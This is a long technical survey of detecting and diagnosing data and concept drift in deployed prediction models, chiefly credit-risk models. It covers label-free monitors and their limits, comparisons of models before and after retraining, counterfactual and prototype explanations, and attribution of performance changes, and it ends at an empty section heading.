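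Hallberg Szabadváry trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and monitored its confidence. He then replaced each digit with a letter that the model classified with similar confidence. The monitor raised no alarm, even though a model trained only on digits cannot recognise letters. Letters chosen without regard to confidence quickly set off an alarm.

Any shift can be detected if the score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a case under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. A classifier that separates old from new inputs approximates this ratio, so with enough data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, the inputs are enough to detect any shift in P(X).

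### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal pure concept shift

A pure concept shift changes P(Y|X) and leaves P(X) as it was, like the rise in interest rates in the small model. No statistic computed without new labels can detect it, and the proof is short. Any such statistic T has the form

T = t(features of the new batch, random numbers)

The function t may use the frozen model, the explanation method, the reference data and their old labels. T could be a KS distance, the average confidence, the AUC of a detector on attributions or a combination of these. If the distribution of the batch stays the same, so does the distribution of T, and an alarm that goes off whenever T exceeds some limit is as likely as it was before the shift. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent therefore raises an alarm for 5 per cent of pure concept shifts, however many applicants it uses.

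Sanderink states the same result as an AUC of exactly 0.5 and adds the condition that the distribution of the whole batch must stay the same. If a broker starts sending several members of the same family together, each applicant may still look like a random draw from the old distribution, but the applicants within a batch become more alike, which a monitor could detect.

Sanderink also tested the limit with a model that predicts errors from the inputs, similar to the one Amoukou and colleagues used. Averaged over 10,000 images, the predicted errors separated corrupted images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUC was 0.500.

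Disagreement between models can reveal a pure concept shift only if one of the models has learned from new labels. Solozobov (2026) suggests in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* that disagreement without a change in the features makes concept shift more probable. But a pure concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and two frozen models still disagree on the same inputs as before, so the shift cannot change their disagreement rate.

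Such shifts can be deliberate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a companion study by Solozobov, describes attacks in which fraudsters change their methods but keep the input distribution the same.

### Two tests from 2026

Solozobov tested the limit on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. A logistic regression trained on loans from 2008 made predictions for each of the next ten years. Four monitors compared each year with 2008: one covered the features, one the predicted risks, and two the model's confidence.

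Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of 3 per cent of the loans in 2009, rising to 25 per cent from 2013 on, and left the features unchanged. If the flipped loans were a random sample, the flips raised the default rate in 2013 from 16 to 33 per cent. In all ten years, the four monitors gave exactly the same values as without the flips.

The monitors did raise many alarms, but the changed outcomes caused none of them. Borrowers had changed so much since 2008 that the feature monitor exceeded its alarm limit every year, and all four monitors exceeded theirs from 2012 on. In another run, Solozobov added noise to three features, once with the original outcomes and once with up to 20 per cent of them flipped. The monitors gave identical values for both versions, so they could not show whether the flips had also changed P(Y|X).

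The companion study used 590,540 online transactions from a period of 182 days. The inputs hardly changed by themselves in that time, and flipping the outcomes again had no effect on the monitors. Solozobov describes the zero result as a structural verification. The monitors never read the outcomes, so any other result would have pointed to a fault in the software. (Solozobov also cites Hallberg Szabadváry for a changed relation between features and outcomes under constant inputs. The simulated shift was the opposite, with constant relations and changed inputs.)

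Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, made a more specific change. They built a simulator from a survey about mental health in technology companies, using fitted equations to describe how the answers depend on one another. A boosted-tree classifier used 22 answers to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. One important answer was how much the respondent's mental health interfered with work. They weakened the effect of this answer on treatment in 20 steps, by up to 50 per cent, as if employees suffered as much as before but increasingly turned to self-help. Precision, the share of predicted treatment-seekers who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

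The standard monitors gave no useful warning. KS tests on the classifier's three most important features never produced a p-value below 0.24. A monitor based on principal component analysis, which compresses and rebuilds the data much like a linear autoencoder, never reached its alarm limit.

Lafrance and colleagues write that no unsupervised detector raised an alert, but their results contradict this. The largest Jensen–Shannon divergence among the 22 features exceeded its limit at 14 of the 21 points they measured, including the starting point. The weakened link cannot have caused these alarms. In the simulator, treatment depends on other answers but no answer depends on treatment, so the inputs had the same distribution throughout. The largest of 22 noisy measurements is often high by chance, and a team that acted on these alarms would have been responding to a real problem only by coincidence.

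They also simulated a monitor that raised an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points. With immediate labels, the first alarm came at step 6, when the link had weakened by 15 per cent. With labels delayed by one week, it came at step 10. With labels delayed by one month, no alarm came before the simulation ended, after about five weeks.

### Which labels or assumptions remove the limit

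Outcomes for some of the new cases make concept shift detectable in principle. The reason is visible in the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a labelled case:

P_new(x,y) / P_ref(x,y) = [P_new(x) / P_ref(x)] × [P_new(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)]

If P(Y|X) has not changed, the last factor is 1, and knowing the outcome as well as the features does not help to tell old cases from new ones. The lender can therefore train two classifiers to separate old cases from new, one on the features and one on the features and outcomes, and check whether the second does better, as *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) does with fraud data. In the small model it would, because an applicant who has another loan, has not moved and misses two payments must come from the new data.

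*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y). In simulations with 500 cases per sample, its tests for P(X) and P(Y) were about as powerful as the alternatives, and its tests for the two conditional distributions were significantly more powerful. But a lender that has outcomes only for accepted applicants can use the conditional tests only to check whether the relation between features and outcomes has changed among those applicants.

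Partial outcomes can shorten the wait. In the stock-ranking problem, the full outcome is the return over 20 trading days. Averages of predicted errors were barely better than chance at identifying days when the model did badly, with an AUC of about 0.55. A monitor that used returns from the elapsed part of that period reached 0.80. For a lender, a missed first payment might play the same role. Sanderink stresses that outcome data are necessary for a guarantee against pure concept shift but do not alone make detection reliable.

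Without labels, the lender needs an assumption that connects P(Y|X) to P(X). Label shift is one such assumption, because under it a higher default rate also changes the mix of applicants, as with the fraud ring. Covariate shift does not help, because it assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed.

Knowledge about particular events can also help. Leest and colleagues propose that experts describe in advance how each event they can think of would change the features. When the features shift, software compares these descriptions with the new data using Bayes' rule:

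P(event | data) ∝ P(event) × P(data | event)

Suppose an advertising campaign and a fraud ring would both raise the share of recent movers by the same amount. That share then does not help to distinguish them. But suppose the lender's experts also expect the campaign to raise phone applications to 80 per cent and the fraud ring to leave them at 50. If eight of the next ten applicants use a phone, the data are

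0.8⁸ × 0.2² / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

times as probable under the campaign. In simulations, Leest and colleagues used a ratio of 5 as the threshold. Events were easier to identify when the experts' estimates were accurate and confident, and inaccurate estimates did less damage when the experts had admitted that they were unsure.

The features only help to identify the event; the experts have to know whether a campaign leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. An event that nobody has described may go unrecognised, and one that doesn't change the features will still go undetected.

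A simulator like the one built by Lafrance and colleagues can at least show a lender where to spend a limited labelling budget. They separately weakened the causal links of the five features with the largest average attributions. Precision fell below 0.7 only when they weakened the link between work interference and treatment, by about a third (95 per cent interval: 21 to 44 per cent). It did not fall below 0.7 when they weakened any of the other four by 50 per cent. These figures depend on the fitted causal model, but they suggest which link to check first when new outcomes arrive.

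## What does comparing the model before and after retraining reveal?

Once enough outcomes are known, the lender can fit a new model to them and compare it with the old one. Unlike a label-free monitor, this comparison can reveal a change in P(Y|X), but the two models may also differ for reasons unrelated to drift.

### How often the models disagree

The simplest measure is the average difference between the two models' predictions for the same applicants:

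d = average of |f_old(x) − f_new(x)|

If the predictions are decisions coded as 0 and 1, d is the share of applicants on whom the models disagree. Stępka and Stefanowski compute d on the old and new data combined. They assume that concept drift changes the function a model learns and so makes the models disagree, but it is less safe to infer drift from disagreement.

Companies that regularly update their models call this disagreement predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an old model with 90 per cent accuracy and a new one with 91 per cent. The two disagree on 1 per cent of cases if the new model corrects some of the old one's mistakes and makes no new ones, and on 19 per cent if they never make a mistake on the same case. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so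 19 per cent is the maximum. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states the general rule that disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates.

A disagreement of 50 per cent therefore means that at least one model is wrong on a quarter or more of the applicants, which is hard to attribute to chance if both models did well in testing. A disagreement of 10 per cent can easily arise without drift if each model has an error rate of 10 per cent. The lender can find out how much disagreement is normal by training several models on resampled reference data and measuring how often they disagree.

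It also matters which applicants the models disagree on. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that most of the cases that change after an update are often ones on which equally good models already disagree. A changed decision on such an applicant is weak evidence of drift. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) describes where two models disagree by training a third model to predict the disagreement and expressing it as decision rules. A lender might learn, for instance, that the models differ mainly on applicants with short credit histories and high incomes. The rules only approximate the real differences, but the method needs no access to either model's internals.

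### Different reasons for the same decision

Two models can make the same prediction for every applicant in the data and still use different rules. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares counterfactual explanations for cases that both models classify correctly.

Suppose an applicant is one unit short of the approval limit on both income and savings. The old model uses only income and the new one uses only savings, so each rejects the applicant. The smallest change that would lead to approval is one more unit of income under the old model, or (1, 0), and one more unit of savings under the new model, or (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between these two changes is 0; it would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for linear models, this cosine equals the cosine of the angle between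 the models' weight vectors, so a single applicant is enough to measure how differently the two models weigh the features.

Comparing counterfactuals can find this difference because, unlike counting disagreements among existing applicants, it tests the models on applicants who are not in the data.

Artelt and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree on applicants aged 35 or younger, then refitted it on applicants of all ages. Under the new tree, asking for a larger loan would have turned a refusal into an approval in a few cases. When the researchers added some of the old counterfactuals to the training data as labelled examples, such cases almost disappeared.

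The experiment shows that the comparison can find a bad rule, but not that drift caused it. The two batches differed in age rather than time, and a tree can change simply because it has different training cases. For example, *ReasonX* (2026) split a dataset on adults' incomes into two equal halves and trained a small decision tree on each with the same settings. Some of the counterfactual rules and examples from the first tree were not fully valid for the second.

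Artelt and colleagues also propose examining only the cases where the two models' explanations differ most. In data from smartphone motion sensors, the 500 most affected cases, about a third of the test set, showed the same changes as the full set, with less noise. Examining fewer cases saves work, but selecting those with the largest differences would also exaggerate random ones. A fair check would select cases the same way for two models trained on unshifted data.

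One way to compare the models with less computation is to keep the old counterfactuals and count how many still work with the new model. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tested this on three artificial data streams, using a generator designed to produce counterfactuals that survive changes to the model. They trained each model on 1,000 cases, then updated it on 2,000 more while the data gradually changed. On a stream with a rotating decision boundary, only 29 per cent of the counterfactuals still worked after the updates with logistic regression, and 35 per cent with a decision tree. On another stream, 99 to 100 per cent still worked. A low share shows that the model has changed near the counterfactuals, but drift can occur even when the share is high.

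### One change for a whole group

A lender with 10,000 refused applicants cannot read 10,000 pairs of counterfactuals. A group counterfactual is a single change that reverses the prediction for many similar cases, such as "reduce debts by €4,000" for refused applicants with high incomes.

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, describe an algorithm that finds a small number of such changes. One version works as follows:

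1. Divide the refused applicants into many small clusters.
2. For the centre of each cluster, generate several changes that would lead to approval.
3. Merge the two clusters with the smallest combined distance, which is the distance between their centres plus the distance between their average changes. Repeat until only the desired number of clusters remains.
4. For each remaining cluster, keep the candidate change that works for the most members.

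On five tabular datasets and three model types, four changes were enough to reverse the prediction for at least 95 per cent of the affected people on average.

Stępka and Stefanowski adapted GLANCE to compare models before and after drift. They generate a counterfactual for every case and define the distance between two groups as

distance between centres + (1 − cosine of the angle between changes)

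The distance between two groups whose centres are 0.3 apart is 0.3 if they need changes in the same direction, but 1.3 if the changes are at right angles. When their version merges two groups, it averages the changes instead of choosing one that works, which can fail. Suppose a model approves anyone with either a high enough income or low enough debts. If one applicant needs €4,000 more income and another needs €4,000 less debt, the average change is €2,000 more income and €2,000 less debt, which may not be enough for either.

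They also replaced GLANCE's original method for generating counterfactuals, which gave very different groups depending on the random seed, with FACE, which tends to choose counterfactuals in regions with many data points. They run the algorithm separately for each predicted class, because it otherwise merged groups from different classes near the decision boundary. A standard clustering algorithm, x-means, estimates the number of groups. After retraining, they match each old group with the new group whose centre is closest.

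### Three artificial drifts

Stępka and Stefanowski use these group counterfactuals as their explanation layer, the class means as their data layer, and the disagreement d as their model layer. They also compute d near the centre of each group. They hypothesise that no single layer is enough to interpret drift completely.

To demonstrate this, they created three artificial datasets, each with two features, two classes and several separate groups of points per class. The table shows the results for each dataset.

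| Drift | Class means before and after | Disagreement | Group counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group in class 1 vanishes | Class 0: (0.67, 0.5), unchanged. Class 1: (0.15, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.1) | About 0 | One group missing, moderate changes in the others |
| Two groups swap labels | Class 0: (0.5, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.5). Class 1: (0.5, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.5) | About 0.5 | Two groups exchanged between classes, all changes reversed |
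| Combined drift | Class 0: (0.5, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.4). Class 1: (0.5, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.7) | 0.1 | One group moved and needs a different change, another is missing |

In the first case, the class means showed that class 1 had changed but not how. The two models made nearly identical predictions. The group counterfactuals showed which group had disappeared, and the changes for the remaining groups differed somewhat from before. Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the model's logic had shifted in a way that the other two layers did not reveal.

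When two groups swapped labels, the models from before and after retraining disagreed completely on those groups and not at all on the rest. Stępka and Stefanowski argue that the class means could not show whether the labels had swapped or the groups had moved, and that the disagreement showed the extent of the damage but not its cause. They regard the exchanged centres and reversed changes as conclusive evidence of relabelling.

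The combined drift produced disagreement in only one group, where it was 0.318. If all groups were equally large, this group made up two-sevenths of the old and new data combined, so the overall disagreement would be about 0.09, close to the measured 0.1. The overall figure alone would have made the change look minor. The group counterfactuals showed that this group had moved, that it needed a different change than before to alter its prediction, and that a group in the other class had vanished.

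### Could simpler checks have found the same changes?

The case for using three layers depends on how much each could show alone, and class means are a very weak summary of labelled data. A better summary would divide the points into clusters and compare each cluster's number of cases and share of each label before and after.

In the first case, such a count would find two clusters in class 1 before the drift and one afterwards. Stępka and Stefanowski's own method depends on a similar count. Their version of GLANCE produces as many groups as it is told to, and x-means estimates that number from the data. The explanation layer can therefore hardly take all the credit for discovering that a group had vanished. If the two groups were equally large, even the class means would reveal where the missing one had been:

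2 × (0.15, 0.5) − (0.1, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.9)

The model layer's near-zero disagreement was correct in this case, because retraining had made almost no difference to the predictions. For a lender that has lost one broker's clients, this may be the most useful finding, because it means the old model is still adequate for the remaining applicants.

The loss of data could also explain the altered counterfactuals, even if the model stayed the same, because FACE looks for counterfactuals where there are many data points. Suppose a group in class 0 lies at (0.67, 0.9). Before the drift, FACE could direct it to the class 1 group at (0.2, 0.9), a change of roughly (−0.47, 0). Once the class 1 group has vanished, the nearest dense region of class 1 is around (0.1, 0.1), and the change becomes roughly (−0.57, −0.8). To check whether the model had changed too, one could compute counterfactuals for the old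 model with the new data and for the new model with the old data. Stępka and Stefanowski do not report such a test.

In the second case, the labelled data already point to the right answer. If the classes are equally large, the swap changes each class's mean but leaves the overall mean at (0.5, 0.5). This does not prove that P(X) is unchanged, but a test such as MMD could check the rest of the distribution. If it found no difference, the changed class means would have to come from a change in how labels relate to features.

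Counting the labels in each cluster would be more direct. The reported means fit four equal groups at the corners of a square, with class 0 at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2) and class 1 at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8). If the groups at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) swap labels, the class means become those in the table. The count would show four groups in the same places as before, two of them with the opposite label.

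No model or explanation computed from two samples, one from before the shift and one from after, can show whether the groups swapped labels or positions. If a class 0 group moves from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8) and an otherwise identical class 1 group moves the other way, the joint distribution of features and labels is the same as if the groups had stayed in place and swapped labels. The lender could tell the difference only by following individual cases over time.

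The combined drift is the hardest of the three to diagnose, but cluster counts would again reveal the missing group. With equally large groups, the class means suggest that the missing group was at (0.8, 0.7) and that a group in class 0 moved up by 0.2. Comparing the model before and after retraining also shows that this movement changed some of its decisions.

Like a frozen model, the retrained model and its explanations cannot contain any information about the drift that isn't in the labelled data, but they can show how the drift affected the model's rules. The hypothesis that no layer is sufficient is therefore plausible for the summaries that Stępka and Stefanowski chose, but they did not show that it holds for the data layer itself.

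Stronger methods for the data layer were available. *What is different between these datasets?* (2024) presents tools for explaining differences between two datasets, on the grounds that basic statistics such as means and variances do not reveal enough. In *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift* (2022), Hinder, Artelt and colleagues locate the affected data, group them and explain the drift with counterfactuals. A fair test would compare the three layers with methods like these on drifts whose causes the analyst does not know in advance. It would also have to give every method labels, since all three of Stępka and Stefanowski's layers use them. Finding out whether a combination helps without labels would need a separate test.

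Stępka and Stefanowski acknowledge that their artificial data have an unusually clear group structure. Both x-means and GLANCE may work badly on evenly spread data, and they leave real data streams with overlapping classes, noise and outliers to future work. Lending data are likely to have all of these. Stępka and Stefanowski also did not test whether people make better diagnoses with three layers than with one. Stefanowski's *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) repeats the argument for combining layers but calls the evaluation of explanations over time one of the hardest open problems in the field. It also cites a review in which 97 per cent of the papers examined said that explanations serve users, though most included no user study.

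The three cases show that drift can leave a retrained model's predictions almost unchanged, and that the old and retrained models can disagree little overall but a lot within a single group. They also show that group counterfactuals can present such changes in a few lines when the groups are clear.

### Comparing typical cases

Prototypes, real cases typical of each class, can also summarise a model. *Explaining Data Changes with Prototypes* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) uses them to explain a random forest before and after a change in the data.

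The method looks for cases that are close to many others of their class, with closeness measured by how the forest's trees group them. In the version presented by Karolczak (2025) in *Explainable AI*, the distance between two cases is 1 minus the share of trees that put them in the same final branch. If two applicants end up together in one tree out of three, their distance is ⅔. Applicants with very different incomes can therefore be close if they often end up in the same final branch.

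Karolczak and Stefanowski propose three measures for comparing the old and new prototypes: the distance from each prototype to its nearest counterpart in the other set, the movement of the prototypes' centre, and the effect of assigning cases to different prototypes. If the typical defaulter used to have high debts and now has a short credit history, a loan officer could see the change by looking at the two prototypes side by side.

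They also built a drift detector, RACE-P, which performed competitively with two established detectors, ADWIN and Page–Hinkley. This suggests that prototypes can help detect drift, but not that they explain its cause. Retraining the forest changes both the distance measure and the pool of applicants, so new prototypes may reflect either change. The lender could separate the two effects by first using the old forest to choose prototypes from the new data, and then replacing the forest.

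### How to correct a 2006 credit model for 2010

The comparison most relevant to the lender uses real mortgages. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, trained one model to predict defaults on Fannie Mae loans from the second quarter of 2006 and another on loans from the second quarter of 2010, after the financial crisis. They then fitted a set of simple rules to the difference between the two models' scores on the 2010 loans. Added to the old model's score, these rules bring it close to the new one's. (Both researchers are affiliated with Stratyfy, a software vendor.)

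There are 15 rules, each based on a single feature, and a constant that applies to everyone. Positive points mean that the 2006 model was too pessimistic about a borrower, and negative points that it was too optimistic. These are some of the rules:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Credit score below 706 | −1.98 |
| Interest rate from 5.25 to below 6 per cent | −2.92 |
| Debt payments at least 43 per cent of income | −0.87 |
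| Total loans at least 80 per cent of the home's value | −0.91 |
| Total loans below 55 per cent of the home's value | +0.33 |
| Mortgage insurance of at least 9 per cent | +1.50 |
| Constant for all borrowers | +1.71 |

The raw default rates seem to contradict the rule for low credit scores. Among borrowers with scores below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36 per cent in 2006 to 2.77 per cent in 2010. But lenders had become much stricter, so the low-score borrowers who still got a mortgage in 2010 were better in other respects. When Lesnik and Schäfer applied the 2006 model to the 2010 borrowers, it predicted a default rate of 2.4 per cent. The actual rate was about 15 per cent higher. If the 2006 model was accurate for its own time, risk had increased for borrowers with the same recorded features, and the default rate fell because the mix of borrowers was safer.

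This diagnosis is useful, and comparing default rates alone would not have revealed it. But the lender could find the same gap without the rules or the second model, by applying the old model to new loans and comparing its predictions with the outcomes in each range of credit scores. The rules help by showing many such gaps at once. Lesnik and Schäfer do not give a confidence interval for the difference between 2.4 and 2.77 per cent.

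The points are also easy to misread one at a time. A score below 706 subtracts 1.98 points, but the constant adds 1.71, so the rule mainly describes a decline relative to borrowers with higher scores. American lenders usually require mortgage insurance on loans above 80 per cent of the home's value, so many borrowers who lose 0.91 points for a large loan also gain 1.50 for the insurance. Judging by these two features alone, the old model rated those borrowers too low. Lesnik and Schäfer recognise that rules often apply together and suggest examining common combinations.

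The claim that the credit-score rule reveals the "pure deterioration of creditworthiness" is too strong, however. The rule controls only for the features in the other rules, and only approximately. If lenders in 2010 also checked documents more carefully, or if low-score borrowers differed in some unrecorded way, the points would include those effects.

The largest correction in the table, −2.92 points for interest rates from 5.25 to below 6 per cent, shows how a rule can be accurate without describing a change in borrowers' circumstances. A typical 30-year US mortgage cost about 6.6 per cent in spring 2006 and about 4.9 per cent in spring 2010, so 5.5 per cent was a low rate in 2006 and a high one in 2010. Since lenders tend to charge riskier borrowers more, borrowers who took out loans at that rate in 2006 were probably safer than those who did so in 2010.

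In that case P(Y|X) has changed, and the old model needs correcting. But Lesnik and Schäfer suggest that experts could adjust this rule to simulate a sharp rise in central bank rates. That would be a mistake if the rule mostly reflects which borrowers were paying 5.5 per cent in each year. A lender could check this by replacing the interest rate with its difference from the market average and refitting the models. If the correction then shrank, the problem would be how the feature was recorded.

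## How is a change in predictions or accuracy traced to its causes?

A lender that knows its model has gone wrong needs to find the cause to decide what to fix. Several methods split a change in the model's average prediction or average loss into parts that add up to the total, and attribute each part to one change in the data. Some work before new outcomes arrive, but they explain only the predictions or rely on strong assumptions. With outcomes, a lender can also distinguish a change in who applies from a change in how likely similar applicants are to default.

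### Which applicants changed the average prediction?

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests and gives everyone who reaches the same final branch, or leaf, the same prediction. The tree's average prediction therefore depends only on how often applicants pass each test. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to explain, without needing labels, why the average has changed.

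The earlier model that predicts a default risk of 15 per cent for short credit histories and 5 per cent for long ones is a tree with a single split. The tree uses no other information about applicants, so the rise in the share with short histories from 20 to 60 per cent during the student campaign accounts for the whole increase in its average prediction, from 7 to 11 per cent.

Most lenders use ensembles of many trees. For an ensemble, ShapShift describes the whole model through one of its trees and adds a term for whatever that tree doesn't capture. Suppose the ensemble's average prediction also rises within each leaf of the one-split tree, from 15 to 18 per cent for short histories and from 5 to 6 per cent for long ones, because the applicants have changed in other ways too. The average over all applicants then rises from 7 to 13.2 per cent.

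| What takes its new value | Average predicted risk, per cent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 |
| Only the share of short histories | 11.0 |
| Only the averages within the leaves | 8.4 |
| Both | 13.2 |

The share of short histories adds 4 points if it changes first and 4.8 if it changes second. ShapShift takes the mean over both orders, 4.4 points, which is the Shapley calculation with frequencies in place of features. The leaf averages add 1.4 or 2.2 points, with a mean of 1.8, and this 29 per cent of the rise remains unexplained. The method repeats the calculation for every tree in the ensemble and keeps the tree that leaves the least unexplained. For a neural network, it grows a separate tree.

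With more splits, the method can separate changes that move the average prediction in opposite directions. Suppose the tree also divides applicants with short histories by income, predicting 20 per cent for low earners and 10 per cent for the rest, and the share of low earners in this group falls from 50 to 30 per cent during the campaign. The average prediction then rises by only 2.8 points, because the change in the share of applicants with short histories adds 3.6 points and the smaller share of low earners among them subtracts 0.8.

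These are shares within a group because the shares of all leaves must add up to 100 per cent. Raising one leaf's share therefore lowers others, and the result depends on which ones. When Bewley and colleagues tried leaf shares in an artificial example, a leaf that held 25 per cent of the cases both before and after the shift still got a positive contribution.

The test of ShapShift used 250 shifts in US census data, each between two random combinations of state and year. With seven frequencies per explanation, the unexplained part of the change averaged less than 6 per cent for every type of model, though it was occasionally much larger. Each model had been trained on both samples, whereas a deployed model has seen only the reference data, so more could remain unexplained in practice. A further check reweighted the data to give one subgroup at a time its new frequency. The resulting changes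 in the average prediction had a median correlation above 0.998 with the contributions calculated by ShapShift, but this is nearly the same calculation, so it mainly confirms the arithmetic.

A change in predictions can have more than one nearly complete explanation. A random forest that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant gave a malignancy rate 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The best of its 100 trees left 0.4 per cent of this fall unexplained and attributed most of the fall to a higher share of cases with few normal nucleoli, a feature of the cell nucleus. But the trees left only 11.5 per cent unexplained on average, so many others would have given fairly complete explanations based on other subgroups. Bewley and colleagues themselves warn that each contribution depends on which other factors are in the calculation. The unexplained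 percentage is also misleading if large contributions cancel out, because the total used as the denominator is then close to zero.

### Estimating a loss without new labels

A higher average prediction may be correct, so ShapShift cannot show whether the model has become less accurate. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) also estimates the loss and divides it among the features. Its method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), uses optimal transport to pair each new case with an old one, minimizing the total squared distance within pairs. XPE then assigns the old case's label to the new one.

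Suppose a new applicant with an income of €25,000 and debts of €11,000 is matched with an old applicant who had an income of €27,000 and debts of €8,000, and who repaid. The model predicts a default risk of 10 per cent for the old values and 40 per cent for the new ones. It predicts 30 per cent if only the debts change and 15 per cent if only the income changes. If the loss is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, it rises by 30 points. Debts add 20 points if they change first and 25 if they change second, so they are assigned the average, 22.5 points, and income is assigned the other 7.5.

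XPE relies on the assumption that the shift has changed the inputs but not the labels that go with them. Formally, some transformation T turns old cases into new ones, and a shift is ε-approximately label-preserving if

distance between P_new(Y | T(x)) and P_old(Y | x) ≤ ε for every old case x

where the distance is total variation. For losses between 0 and 1, Decker and colleagues prove that the estimated average loss is then within 2ε of the true one. If no applicant's default probability has changed by more than 2 percentage points, the estimate is off by at most 4. The proof takes T as given, but in practice optimal transport has to guess it.

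This assumption suits a dirty camera lens, since a speck on the image of a handwritten 4 does not turn it into a 9, but not the student campaign. When both samples are the same size and the pairing is one-to-one, XPE uses every old label exactly once, so the estimated default rate stays at 7 per cent however the applicants change, even though the true rate is 11 per cent.

Decker and colleagues simulated eight kinds of image damage on four datasets. They undid the damage in parts of each image and compared how much the model's loss fell with the loss that XPE had attributed to those parts. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 for XPE and never exceeded 0.32 for two simpler methods based on ordinary attributions. They also trained a model to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices. As the share of women in the new data rose, XPE, unlike the simpler methods, attributed more of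 the loss to the frequencies that distinguish men's voices from women's.

The results for tables are much weaker. On four datasets with two models each, the researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared the loss that XPE attributed to the column with the true change. Seven of the eight correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, and the eighth was 0.43. With 500 cases, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.09. XPE beat the simpler methods every time, but a lender could not rely on it to find the damaged column. Deleting a value does not change whether anyone repays, so the assumption about labels did not cause the weak results, but the pairing may have.

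A variant called XPPE needs no borrowed labels because it explains changes in the model's uncertainty instead of its loss. Its correlations on the same tables ranged from −0.02 to 0.42.

### Did the applicants change, or only their records?

Suppose the lender's connection to the credit bureau fails for a random half of all applicants, and the software records a missing history as a short one. The share of applicants recorded as having short histories rises from 20 per cent to 60 per cent (20 + ½ × 80), as it did in the student campaign.

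| Per cent | Before | Student campaign | Failed connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded short histories | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Average predicted risk | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| True default rate | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| True default rate among recorded short histories | 15 | 15 | 8.3 |
| Default rate estimated by importance weighting | – | 11 | 11 |
| Default rate estimated by pairing (XPE) | – | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the lender approves only applicants with a predicted risk below 10 per cent. It then refuses 60 per cent of all applicants after either the campaign or the fault. After the campaign, these refusals are correct under the lender's rule. After the fault, two-thirds of the refused applicants have long histories and a true risk of 5 per cent, which is below the lender's threshold. ShapShift gives the same explanation for both events. Importance weighting is right only about the campaign, and pairing is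 right only about the fault.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) shows the same reversal with a model that predicts which subscriptions to a music streaming service will lapse. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted lapses that are correct with the share of actual lapses that the model predicts.

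| Simulated change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users become less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records are lost for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred together, assuming that nothing had happened gave a better estimate than either method.

The proposed solution is to record what the data pipeline does and to reproduce its faults on old cases whose outcomes are known. For the lender, it would work as follows:

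1. Log every lookup at the credit bureau, and find that half of them fail.
2. Replace the credit histories of a random half of the reference applicants with short ones, but keep their outcomes.
3. Reweight the reference applicants to match the new population, using only data that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the frozen model on the altered records and measure its performance.
5. Undo one fault and measure again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing it.

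In step 3, the applicants whose lookups succeeded can be used to check whether the population has changed. If 20 per cent of them have short histories, it has not changed in this respect. If 60 per cent do, both the campaign and the fault have occurred. This check works only if lookup failures are unrelated to the kind of applicant.

In tests on 15 tabular datasets with simulated faults, the method usually gave the best estimates, though not always by much. On Lending Club loan data with missing values, its estimate of accuracy was off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for importance weighting, 1.6 for optimal transport and 6.7 for assuming no change. For the F1 score on the same loans, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate than the new method. On the streaming data, the errors for accuracy were 3.0, 4.9, 6.3 and 13.5 points, in the same order.

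The estimated repair gains may be more useful, because an operations team often has several alarms and limited time. A simulation covered twelve weeks at the streaming service and included five faults. In week 6, a failed join of the user-profile table affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. A wrong mapping of payment types mattered more. In week 9, the method correctly identified fixing a mix-up of monetary units as the most valuable repair, though it underestimated the gain. Without the adjustment for the changed population, the same repair would have appeared slightly harmful.

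The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. Like importance weighting, it assumes that the relation between people's true features and their outcomes has not changed. The tests also favoured the method, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the operator had identified every fault. When they left some faults unidentified, the estimates became worse but remained useful.

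### How much accuracy did each kind of shift cost?

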